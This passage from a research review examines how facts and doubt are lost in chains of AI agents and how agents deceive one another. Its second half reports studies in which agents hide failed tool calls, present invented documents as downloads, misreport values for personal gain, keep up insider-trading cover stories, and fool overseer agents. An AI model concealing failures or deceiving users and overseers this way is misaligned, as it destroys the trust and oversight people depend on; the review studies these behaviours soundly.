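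Their mathematical result is more general. Let Y be the correct answer, M₀ the original information and M₁ to M_L the successive messages, each written from the one before. The quantity I(Y; M₀ | M₁) is the information about Y that M₀ contains beyond what M₁ contains. If one scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the best achievable score falls over the whole chain by

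I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

None of these terms can be negative. As long as nothing new enters the chain, each handoff preserves the useful information or loses some of it, and the total loss is the sum of the losses at each handoff.

Suppose, for example, that half of all research reports contain strong evidence, and 90% of the drugs they describe work. The other half contain weak evidence, and only 30% of those drugs work. An ideal reader can tell from the producer's message which kind of report it read. In both cases, the summariser writes that a trial shows the drug works, so an ideal reader of the summary can only assume the average, 60%. The reader's uncertainty about whether a drug works rises from 0.68 bits to 0.97 bits, and this entire loss of about 0.3 bits of information occurs at the summariser's handoff. The relay then drops the mention of the trial,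 but this loses no further information, because the summariser mentioned a trial whether the evidence was strong or weak.

This is an appealing way to divide up a loss, but it does not measure deception. An agent that always stated the opposite of the truth would lose no information, since an ideal reader who knew its habit could reverse every message. The formula also describes averages over many cases, not the history of a single false answer. Finally, it concerns the best possible use of each message. Real agents can overlook information they receive, so a later agent may still improve on an earlier one.

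### Access to the source

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the original problem helps later agents recover from an error. Four agents worked in sequence on 120 arithmetic problems. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the answer and the fourth formatted it. The researchers inserted a wrong intermediate result into the first agent's message. Chains running on the model Qwen3-14B retained 37% of the accuracy they had without the error when each later agent saw only the message before it, and 69% when the three later agents could also read the original problem.

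Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the agent immediately after the error. The extra length of the prompt did not explain the benefit, since the chains retained only 22% when the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Passing on all earlier messages was no substitute for showing the problem, because those messages also contained the error.

An inspector, an agent that checks the others' work, depended on the source in the same way. On both Qwen models tested, an inspector that could not see the problem changed no answers. An agent that cannot see the problem bears little responsibility for letting a false claim through.

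An agent that can see the source may still not rely on it. In tests on two other models, the researchers showed the later agents the problem but replaced the wrong message with an uninformative line. Accuracy rose by 21 points for Phi-4 and 12.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so the wrong message had been causing these agents to fail problems they could otherwise have solved. Responsibility in such a case seems shared, because the first agent's error misled the later agents, but they also had what they needed to find the right answer.

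### Chains that correct themselves

A chain may improve an answer when every agent can see the original request. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

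The researchers also tracked what happened to claims as they passed from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them, made 19% less wrong, left 21% as false as before, and made 7% worse. In a further 15% of cases, agents deleted a claim or made a correct one wrong. A chain can therefore lower its rate of false claims partly by deleting claims. The deletions and new errors may also be why factual accuracy, which was measured separately, fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

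However, only part of the improvement is due to the chain. GPT-5.3's average score across the main runs exactly matches the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the score of third agents. The models therefore appear to have worked in a fixed order, with the most reliable one last. In separate runs where the researchers varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34 when it came last, better than the 0.42 it scored when it came first, but worse than LLaMA's 0.26 to 0.27 in last place. Both the model and its position therefore mattered. An operator who compared the error rates of agents in a fixed chain could easily blame an agent for errors caused by its position.

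### Passing on what no agent has understood

Zeng's briefs gave every fact in the first message, but in real work agents often have to discover the facts as they go. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps and must work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. Each attempt earns a score from 0 to 5. Liu compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The rules of every game fit into a note of that length, and even the weakest model did well when it received a note containing them.

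All six models did worse as a chain. For four of them, including the two strongest, eight agents in a row ended up about where the single agent had been after four attempts. To find out why, Liu changed one thing at a time. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four attempts, in the ten games where its chain fell furthest behind:

| What the writer of the note sees | What the next agent receives | Score |
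|---|---|---|
| The previous note and one attempt | 300 characters | 1.65 |
| The record of all attempts so far | 300 characters | 3.47 |
| No note | The record of all attempts so far | 4.29 |
| No handoff: one agent plays throughout | Its own memory | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had been there throughout, so changing agents caused no loss. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points. Repeatedly summarising the summary lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, repeated summarising accounted for only 40% of the loss.

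Liu's explanation is that agents write conclusions in their notes. When a rule takes several attempts to work out, the first agents have not yet worked it out when they write their notes, so they leave out observations whose importance they cannot see. The next agent then cannot combine those observations with its own.

In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a rule that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next note 89% of the time. A missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. These errors arose within the chains, and each successive agent had fresh experience that might have contradicted them. Zeng's finding that false claims persist is therefore not limited to weak models, although a strong model with its own evidence preserves errors less reliably than truths.

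### The author of the instructions

How an agent changes a message depends heavily on its instructions. Zeng's strong model preserved nearly everything, but it had been told to reissue the complete brief. Zeng warns that chains that deliberately compress messages are a different case. With the weak model, prose written under the precision instruction lost a third less in transit than free prose. In the experiment by Ao and colleagues, the first agent withheld the answer because its prompt told it to.

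Whoever writes the instructions therefore helps cause the omissions. Suppose a developer tells the summariser in variant 2 to answer in one sentence, and it would have kept the caveats without that limit. The false belief then depends on both the developer's choice and the summariser's wording. Whether the developer is also to blame depends on what they could have foreseen.

Better instructions do not solve every problem. Liu asked the note writers to revise the inherited note, to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points, or to mark what they had verified, but none of these instructions helped much. Instructions can help preserve a fact that is already in the message, but they cannot supply one that no agent has worked out.

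### What to expect in the drug example

In variant 1, the invented trial should pass along the chain unchanged. The summariser and the relay resemble Zeng's agents after the name swap, since nothing in the message reveals the problem. Their failure to catch the invention is therefore weak evidence of complicity. If each agent saw only the previous message, the agent that first mentioned the trial very probably invented it. To catch the falsehood, the relay would need the research report or a search tool, because the full conversation would only repeat the producer's invention.

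In variant 2, the full conversation would help, because the producer's message contains the caveats. A strong model told to preserve everything would rarely lose the number of patients, so a summary without it suggests a weak model or an instruction to shorten. The operator can find out which by rerunning the summariser, once with a stronger model and once with an instruction to be precise. However, none of Zeng's twelve facts expressed doubt, and a summariser could lose a hedge like "may" more easily than a number like "40".

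Variant 4 resembles drift. Scoring every hop would reveal three small losses, none of which stands out. The operator needs to know whether the losses are larger or more one-sided than ordinary rewriting would produce, and could test this by running the same chain on many research reports and counting which details survive. If the agents regularly keep the name of the hospital but drop the number of patients, a general tendency to lose details does not explain the pattern. Even this would not prove an intention to persuade, since Perez and colleagues found that texts can move steadily in one direction when the agents have no such aim.

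## How doubt is lost between agents and how it can be kept

An investigator can see when a summariser has deleted the word "may", but doubt can also disappear before an agent writes anything. For example, an agent about to search the web may consider several queries almost equally promising, but the search tool accepts only one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of loss in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*.

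### A near-tie and a firm choice

Suppose an agent has three possible queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it always sends the most probable query, the search tool receives the same text in both cases. The same thing happens when an agent has to pick one answer, one source or one value for a form. Shi and colleagues describe the interface as a function Φ that turns a probability distribution π over possible outputs into a single output y:

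y = Φ(π)

Many distributions lead to the same y, so nobody can work back from y to π. A later agent can still assess y itself, for instance by noticing that the search results are thin. But any assessment that uses only y must be the same for the near-tie and the firm choice.

In confidence laundering, an uncertain intermediate result comes to look certain, and later agents trust it too much. This can happen even if no agent hides anything, partly because of the form of the output. A complete query looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked it.

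Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the next agent is told only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. If that agent checks his birthplace, it will find nothing wrong.

### How much doubt a message preserves

Shi and colleagues tested how much of a model's doubt a later component can recover from different kinds of message. Qwen-1.5B, a small model, searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which most answers require facts from several sources. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and computed the semantic entropy,

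H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the 20 answers in group i. It is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. Questions with a high value counted as uncertain, and a predictor had to identify them from what the model passed on. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

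| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone revealed little of the doubt behind it, and a description in words preserved more of that doubt than a number did. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because 79% of the questions were uncertain by the paper's strict criterion. If the test used that criterion, a predictor that called every question uncertain would have been about as accurate as the one that read the description.

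A later agent could not have guessed the model's doubt from the difficulty of the question either. The model was uncertain about 78% of the questions that HotpotQA labels easy and 77% of those it labels hard.

This experiment measures whether a model's answers vary, not whether they are false. A producer that invents the same trial 20 times out of 20 counts as certain, so in variant 1 there may be no doubt to pass on.

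Variation can also come from an earlier agent. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each step into a part that arises there and a part that the step inherits. For two steps with outputs Y₁ and Y₂,

H(Y₂) = H(Y₂ | Y₁) + I(Y₂; Y₁)

Suppose the producer is equally likely to write that the drug works or that it does not, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the next agent is a conduit. The producer's message fully determines the conduit's output, so the conduit inherits the whole bit and adds no uncertainty of its own. An operator who reran only the conduit would get the same answer every time and might wrongly conclude that the answer was safe. Duan and colleagues estimate both inherited and added uncertainty by sampling several outputs at every step. This improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single steps, but required many more calls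 to the model.

### Three steps, each right nine times in ten

Suppose each of the three agents in the drug example does its step correctly nine times in ten, their errors are independent, and no agent corrects another. Then all three are right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The user sees an unqualified statement that the drug shortens recovery, and its wording would be the same if the figure were 99%.

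In practice, errors are often correlated. A confusingly written report may mislead all three agents, especially if they run on the same model. If they always fail on the same cases, the chain is right 90% of the time. If their failures never coincide, it is right only 70% of the time. For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

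where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and ρ is the correlation between the successes. With both rates at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability from 81% to 85.5%.

If agents' errors are positively correlated, a chain is therefore more reliable than the estimate from multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities. Agreement between the agents is also weaker evidence that the answer is right, because agents that share their errors may agree on a wrong answer.

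Multiplying the accuracy rates of the steps also gives the wrong result if a later agent can repair an earlier error. Suppose the relay can read the research report and repairs half of the faulty summaries it receives. The first two steps are both right 81% of the time, and repairing half of the remaining 19% raises the share of correct summaries to 90.5%. If the relay still makes its own error one time in ten, the chain is right about 81% of the time, not the 73% that multiplication gives.

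However, a wrong message can mislead even an agent that has the evidence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), Bu and colleagues kept a receiving agent's evidence the same and varied only the message from the agent before it. With the message present, agents abandoned up to 32% of their correct answers. In 94% of audited cases, the change was towards the specific wrong answer in the message. An agent has more reason to trust its own evidence if it knows that the answer in the message was chosen only narrowly over another.

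### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated chain

An agent is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the agents' stated confidences can give the wrong probability of a chain succeeding, even if every agent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a chain has two steps, and each succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence. The product is 25%, but the chain succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed in the same cases, and never if each succeeds only where the other fails.

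Multiplying the figures is correct if each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. To estimate these probabilities, an operator needs past runs in which someone has marked each step as right or wrong. The longer the chain, the fewer runs reach the last steps without an error, so the estimates for those steps are the least reliable.

Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which agents do household tasks. For both models tested, successes tended to occur together, so multiplication gave too low a figure. If a chain's combined confidence is much too high, positive correlation cannot be the cause, and the operator should suspect that individual agents overstate their confidence.

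An operator can calibrate confidence for the whole run instead of combining confidence from each step. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words at each step, such as how they changed between steps, and fitted a simple statistical model to past runs that had succeeded or failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, the average gap between confidence and success was 66 percentage points when agents stated their own confidence and 3 with the new method. But the method's AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones was only 0.644, compared with 0.614 for stated confidence. On a test that agents usually fail, a method can be well calibrated by giving nearly every run a low score.

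A reader can be well calibrated even when the doubt that matters has been completely lost. If a summariser describes strong and weak reports in the same words, a reader who gives every drug the average chance of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which drugs have only weak evidence behind them.

### Four ways to pass doubt on

Developers can attach doubt to a message in several forms.

| Form | What survives | What it costs | Between models of different vendors |
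|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | A rough degree of doubt, and the reason if the agent states it | A few words | Readable, but models differ in how often they hedge |
| Numerical score | A degree of doubt without the reason | Little if the model states it, more if it takes repeated sampling | Readable, but scores from different methods may not be comparable |
| List of alternatives with probabilities | The rival answers and how close they were | A longer message, and often repeated sampling | Readable, if the agents agree on what the alternatives mean |
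| Internal model state | Much of the doubt, including what the model did not put into words | Access to the model's internals and a receiver built to use them | Usually impossible |

**Verbal hedges** are easy to lose. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summarisers and memory compressors often drop an "unverified" mark while keeping the claim. Many doubtful answers have no hedge to begin with. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found none in 75% of the models' wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64% of the time), but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time.

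The meaning of a missing hedge also depends on the model. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that, on the same task, 67% of answers from a Qwen model had no hedge word, compared with 29% of those from a Llama model. An agent used to Llama's messages would read too much confidence into Qwen's.

People don't read hedges as exact figures either. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that various expressions conveyed. The English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful expressions higher values than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident ones lower values. A chain that translates its answer can therefore change how much doubt a reader perceives, even if it translates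 every hedge.

**Numerical scores** vary in quality depending on where they come from, even though they look more precise. Terranova and colleagues compared four sources in 23 open models answering multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then verbal hedges, and last the percentages that the model stated itself. Commercial providers often hide the option probabilities, which leaves operators with the weaker sources.

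The hidden probabilities are not always better. In a puzzle task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1's hidden probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but its choices were right only 53% of the time.

Even an exact score can leave out what the next agent needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Whichever type it sees, each agent can report only a 50% chance of a match. They learn nothing by exchanging these scores, but they can tell whether the connectors match by exchanging the types. In an experiment with more complicated orders, combining exact scores produced 44 correct predictions out of 60, while forwarding the facts produced 60. Scores are enough in other cases, such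 as when three sensors with independent errors measure the state of the same machine.

In the drug example, a relay that holds a retraction notice needs to identify the trial the claim relied on, which it could not do from a score of 30%.

A sender does not have to anticipate everything another agent will need if that agent can ask questions. In another of Chu and Shen's experiments, one agent held a manual and another held the error code to look up. With a tight limit on message length, two Qwen models solved all 100 cases when the agent with the code sent it first, and 74 when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit. But a Gemma model failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. A relay also cannot ask about the size of a trial unless it knows there was a trial or thinks to ask for the evidence.

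**Lists of alternatives** show when answers were nearly tied. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to give each puzzle piece a probability, its average confidence was 55%, close to its success rate of 53%. But when they added similar-looking pieces, errors rose sharply while the model's uncertainty barely changed. The model often moved its confidence to a wrong piece instead of dividing it between the similar ones. A list's usefulness therefore depends on how well the model recognises serious alternatives. Lists are also easier to write for a multiple-choice question, as in the experiment by Ao and colleagues, than for a research report with no fixed set of conclusions.

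**Internal states** preserved the most doubt in the test by Shi and colleagues. A developer can convert them into a score, which loses much of the advantage, or feed them to the next model as additional input, which requires compatible models. An operator who uses a model through a vendor's commercial interface usually cannot access its internal states. Investigators cannot read internal states directly, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the chain.

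### How people respond to hedges

Doubt that reaches the final message still has to affect the user. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, using recorded moves from the puzzle task. A human had described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 had picked one and placed it on a board the human could not see. About 36% of its moves were right. Participants read its message and decided whether to accept the move. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the difference. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, participants accepted only 57% of the wrong moves and still accepted the same share of the right ones.

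For one group, researchers who knew the correct pieces also added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. Participants accepted 34% of these moves, against 59% in the group that saw only the descriptions. For another group, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell less, from 57% to 41%, and this drop could be due to chance.

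The figure for misplaced hedges comes from very few moves, and the researchers did not test its statistical significance, but the results suggest that a hedge helps only if it appears where the errors are. Participants could also compare the description of the piece with the instruction, which the user in the drug example cannot do. Even so, the effect of the descriptions is encouraging. "One trial of 40 patients, which nobody has replicated" is closer to such a description than to a general "I'm not sure", because it gives the user something specific to evaluate.

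If the agents leave out the doubt, the user is unlikely to restore it. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost never withheld judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, 27.5% of their answers were correct, compared with 76% for people without the advice. Paying people for accuracy reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

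### Who had the doubt in variants 2 and 4

In variant 2, the producer expressed its doubt in caveats, which the summariser read and removed, so the relay never saw them. The messages were free text, so the summariser could have kept the caveats. Even a one-sentence limit would have allowed this, for example with "one small, unreplicated trial suggests the drug may help". If the developer had instead given the summariser a field that accepted only "works" or "does not work", the summariser could not have passed on the doubt unless it was able to leave the field blank.

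A confidence score might have made variant 2 worse. The doubt here is about the evidence, but token probabilities and repeated sampling measure how likely a model is to produce a given output. If the summariser would write the same sentence in 19 of 20 runs, it could attach a score of 95%, and the user would probably read this as the chance that the drug works. To avoid this, the developer would have to ask for the probability that the claim is true, and the summariser would have to estimate it from the caveats.

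In variant 4, the producer knew all three qualifications, the summariser received two, and the relay received only "a trial suggests it may". Each had room to keep the qualifications it had. The relay removed the last sign of doubt, but it had the least reason to consider the doubt important, because it had received neither of the facts behind "may".

Required fields for trial size and replication would have made the first two cuts harder to miss. The producer would have had to enter 40 or leave a visible blank, which the relay could have asked about. The relay could still have written "it does", but it would have seen both reasons for doubt first.

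## Agents that mislead other agents on purpose

Messages lose facts and doubts even when no agent has a reason to mislead, so researchers who study deliberate deception need to give an agent a motive. Some instruct it to deceive. Others reward it for a result that deception would help it achieve, or put it in a position where honesty is awkward. Instructing an agent to deceive lets researchers measure how far a falsehood spreads and what harm it does, but measuring how often agents deceive requires an experiment without that instruction, such as the *Trilemma* study, in which agents made excuses for avoiding a colleague.

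### Hiding a failed step

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents running on 11 models simple jobs that they could not complete. The title alludes to employees who mislead their superiors; here, the superior is the user. In 200 tasks, the agents had to answer a question from a file, or download a document and work with it. The researchers broke the file-reading tool, left out the download tool, supplied a file without the answer or asked for a document that did not exist. They also removed explicit pressure and warnings against making things up from the prompts, so any concealment was spontaneous.

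All 11 models concealed failures. When the reading tool was broken, Kimi K2 answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did so least often, in 27.5%. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a similarly named file in the same folder seemed to contain the answer. GLM-4.5 used that file without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it disclosed that it had written the document.

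Their definition compares the agent's report with the record of what it did. Let g be the user's goal, τ the record and R the report. The function Φ is 1 if the record or report indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. The agent deceives if

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

In other words, it reports a success that the record contradicts. As with *DecepEval*, an investigator can apply the test with a log alone.

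The test does not distinguish an agent that hides a failure on purpose from one that always produces an answer. Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats made concealment more frequent. An agent that must return one of four letters has no obvious place to report a broken tool, much like a summariser that can only answer "works" or "does not work". Inventing a document and presenting it as a download is stronger evidence of an intention to mislead, because no answer format requires it. Prompt changes meant to discourage such behaviour had only a limited effect. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

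### An intermediary with its own score

An agent in the middle of a chain can deceive even if everything it receives is accurate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. In each round, a coordinator tells the first drone's agent the true values of four cells. This intermediary reports the values to its partner, waits for it to choose a cell, and then chooses from the rest. The partner has no map and no direct contact with the coordinator. Both agents have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. The researchers thus rewarded the intermediary for doing better than its partner, but did not tell it to lie.

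Over eight games of four rounds each, the intermediary misreported 72 of 128 values, including some in every game. In the first round of one game, the best cell was worth 2 and the second best was worth 1. The intermediary reported them as 0 and 2. Its partner took the cell worth 1, which left the better one for the intermediary. The team earned 3 points, the same as if the intermediary had told the truth and the partner had taken the better cell, so a supervisor who watched only the team's total would not have noticed the deception.

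The most common false reports turned a 2 into a 1 or a 1 into a 2, which suggests that the intermediary was not just copying badly. Some of its lies were riskier. In the last round of the same game, it described a cell worth −1 as worth 1, and the team would have lost points if the partner had chosen it. All eight games used the same incentives, so we can't compare this intermediary with one that had nothing to gain. Removing its personal score would be a natural way to test whether it meant to deceive.

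The relay in variant 3 is in a similar position, since it has information about a retraction that the user can't easily discover. An investigator would want to know what the operator rewarded the relay for, because a relay that scores higher when users act on its answers has a motive to mislead them that a relay scored on accuracy lacks.

### One deceiver among several contributors

One deceptive agent can remove nearly all the benefit of having several agents work on an answer, even when the others are honest. In an early test, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025, *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*) arranged seven agents in three layers. Three agents argued for an answer to a multiple-choice question about a text, three more read these arguments and wrote their own, and the last agent chose an answer without seeing the text. In the most severe case, where each contributor saw only part of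 the text, the team answered 92.8% of questions correctly when all its members were honest, but only 44.3% when the researchers told one agent in the second layer to deceive. The last agent scored 37.9% on its own.

Wolf and colleagues also tested contributors that were wrong without knowing it. They gave these "promoters" the same instructions as honest agents but told them that a wrong answer was right. "Opposers" also argued against the right answer and could invent support for their case. Opposers did more harm, but promoters lowered accuracy too. Since a promoter is not trying to deceive anyone, an investigator cannot infer from the damage alone that an agent lied.

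Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied deception in discussions between newer models. They wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each saw part of the story, and together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. Two of them saw the last move. In half of the runs, the researchers told one of these two witnesses to keep the others from finding the truth. The agents gave testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. The teams ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5.

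Each team had five agents, including a witness who lied only in the deceptive runs. At least three of the other four agents chose the right location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the deceptive ones. In about half of the deceptive runs that failed, most of the four chose the deceiver's location. In the other half, they reached no agreement or decided that they did not know. Teams running on Grok 4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied, so skill at combining evidence did not protect them.

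The agents that couldn't see the last move referred to both witnesses about equally often, but by the end they endorsed the deceiver's account in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25%. The lies were hard to refute, so this gap is not necessarily a sign of extreme gullibility. In the most damaging version, the deceiver invented another move after the real last one. The honest witness's report didn't contradict this lie, so an agent that believed both witnesses would be wrong about where the object was.

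A lie can also keep misleading agents after the liar has left. In another test with GPT-5.5, one of the two witnesses left before the discussion began. The remaining agents found the truth in 93 of 120 runs when it left without testifying, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony first. In the last round of the runs with false testimony, honest agents still referred to that testimony 273 times and accepted it 197 times. An investigator who looked only at the end of such a discussion would find several agents repeating a falsehood, but not the agent that lied.

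### Teams that conceal what they did

A team of agents can also deceive someone outside the team. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated investment firm in which agents receive a confidential tip about a merger. Trading on such a tip is insider trading. In the chain version, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides whether to trade and reports the reasons to a manager. Each agent can read what the earlier ones wrote. The manager then asks directly whether the team knew about the merger in advance.

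No prompt told the agents to trade on the tip, hide it or coordinate a story, so the deception was spontaneous, but the researchers made it tempting. The agents' instructions ranged from ethical to ruthless, and the scenarios added pressures such as a threat to the organisation. The table compares single agents with teams, with results averaged over seven open-weight models and all of these conditions.

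| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, if it hid the reason | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did, almost entirely because they traded on the tip twice as often. After an illegal trade, teams and single agents were about equally likely to conceal the reason.

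Some of this deception was clearly deliberate. Before answering the manager, an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B reasoned that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", then credited its algorithms with a well-timed purchase. Onyame and colleagues also found shared cover stories in the teams' transcripts. But their rates are based on the final decision, the report and the answer to the manager, all of which come from Elena in the chain, so they don't measure how often the agents had settled on a false account beforehand. An investigator would have to read the earlier messages to find that out. Noah never writes to the manager, but it helped deceive them if it suggested the cover story.

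Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, reduced the share of team runs that ended in sustained deception from 62% to 30%. A further stage of training, in which a smaller honest model guided the larger one, reduced it to 15%.

Teams of agents may also behave worse than single agents without lying. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations compared the two on 12 business and software tasks. For most tasks, they scored how well the result followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They did not measure deception. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams in a simulated consultancy scored about 0.48 lower than single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more requests, but this accounted for only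 about 22% of the difference.

Part of the explanation is that warnings got lost within the team. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored the concerns and stopped writing to the agents that had raised them. The agent that wrote the final proposal then worked mainly from the contributions of agents that had gone along with the plan. This resembles the loss of a caveat in the drug example, except that the agents excluded the objectors instead of deleting a phrase. Whether this counts as deception depends on why they did it. An agent concentrating on its own part of a task may have ignored the objection just because it didn't need it for that work.

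The difference between teams and single agents also varied by model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank to about 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients. It stayed at about 0.14 in a task where agents built a system to recommend news articles, some of them false. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. An operator therefore has to test the team itself, because how its members behave alone doesn't reliably predict how they behave together.

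### How often receivers fall for it

Whether a lie does harm depends on the agent that receives it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested overseer agents whose job was to be critical. In three settings, another agent asked the overseer to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. The overseer could consult a policy or other reference document, and every request had a flaw that justified rejecting it. The researchers instructed some requesting agents to deceive, others to persuade honestly and others to use threats.

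The instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from persistence, because these agents could continue after a rejection and the comparison group could not. Among the agents told to deceive, those that made at least one false claim won approval 43% of the time, compared with 27% for those that made none. Agents that lied may also have argued differently, so this gap does not isolate the effect of lying. The gap was much wider for data protection (48% against 16%) than for code (48% against 44%).

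The gap in code review is small because many requests without a recorded false claim succeeded with the help of statements about the live system that the agent had no way of knowing were true. The overseer repeated these statements as fact. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them, so the researchers did not count them as false. The statements are closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to lies, but they worked about as well as lies did.

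Agents also lied when instructed not to. When researchers told them to persuade without fabricating anything, they still made false claims in 57% of exchanges, compared with 3.5% for agents with no instruction to exert influence. Asking an agent afterwards whether it lied is unreliable. Among the agents told to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted its false claims only 18% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

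Overseers were much better at resisting threats. In 80% of the rejections that followed a threat, they mentioned the coercion and usually added that it did not affect their decision. Overseers can see a threat in the message itself, but they have to check a claim to find out that it is false.

An orchestrator that consults several agents can also catch a lie by comparing their answers. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, each with a label indicating, for example, its model family. In every task, the researchers assigned one subagent a harmful goal or told it to ignore a danger, while the other three served the user. Even when another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases, averaged over 16 systems.

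That figure covers all kinds of labels, so it does not measure the effect of a displayed identity. To measure that effect, Mao and colleagues changed the labels. With truthful labels, orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 26% of tasks. When outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own model family, and members of that family appeared to be outsiders, the share rose to 75%. Even after contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the displayed model names raised the share of cases in which the orchestrator adopted the risky answer from 58% to 70%. However, in the examples they describe in detail, the group of models behind the labels also changes, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the labels.

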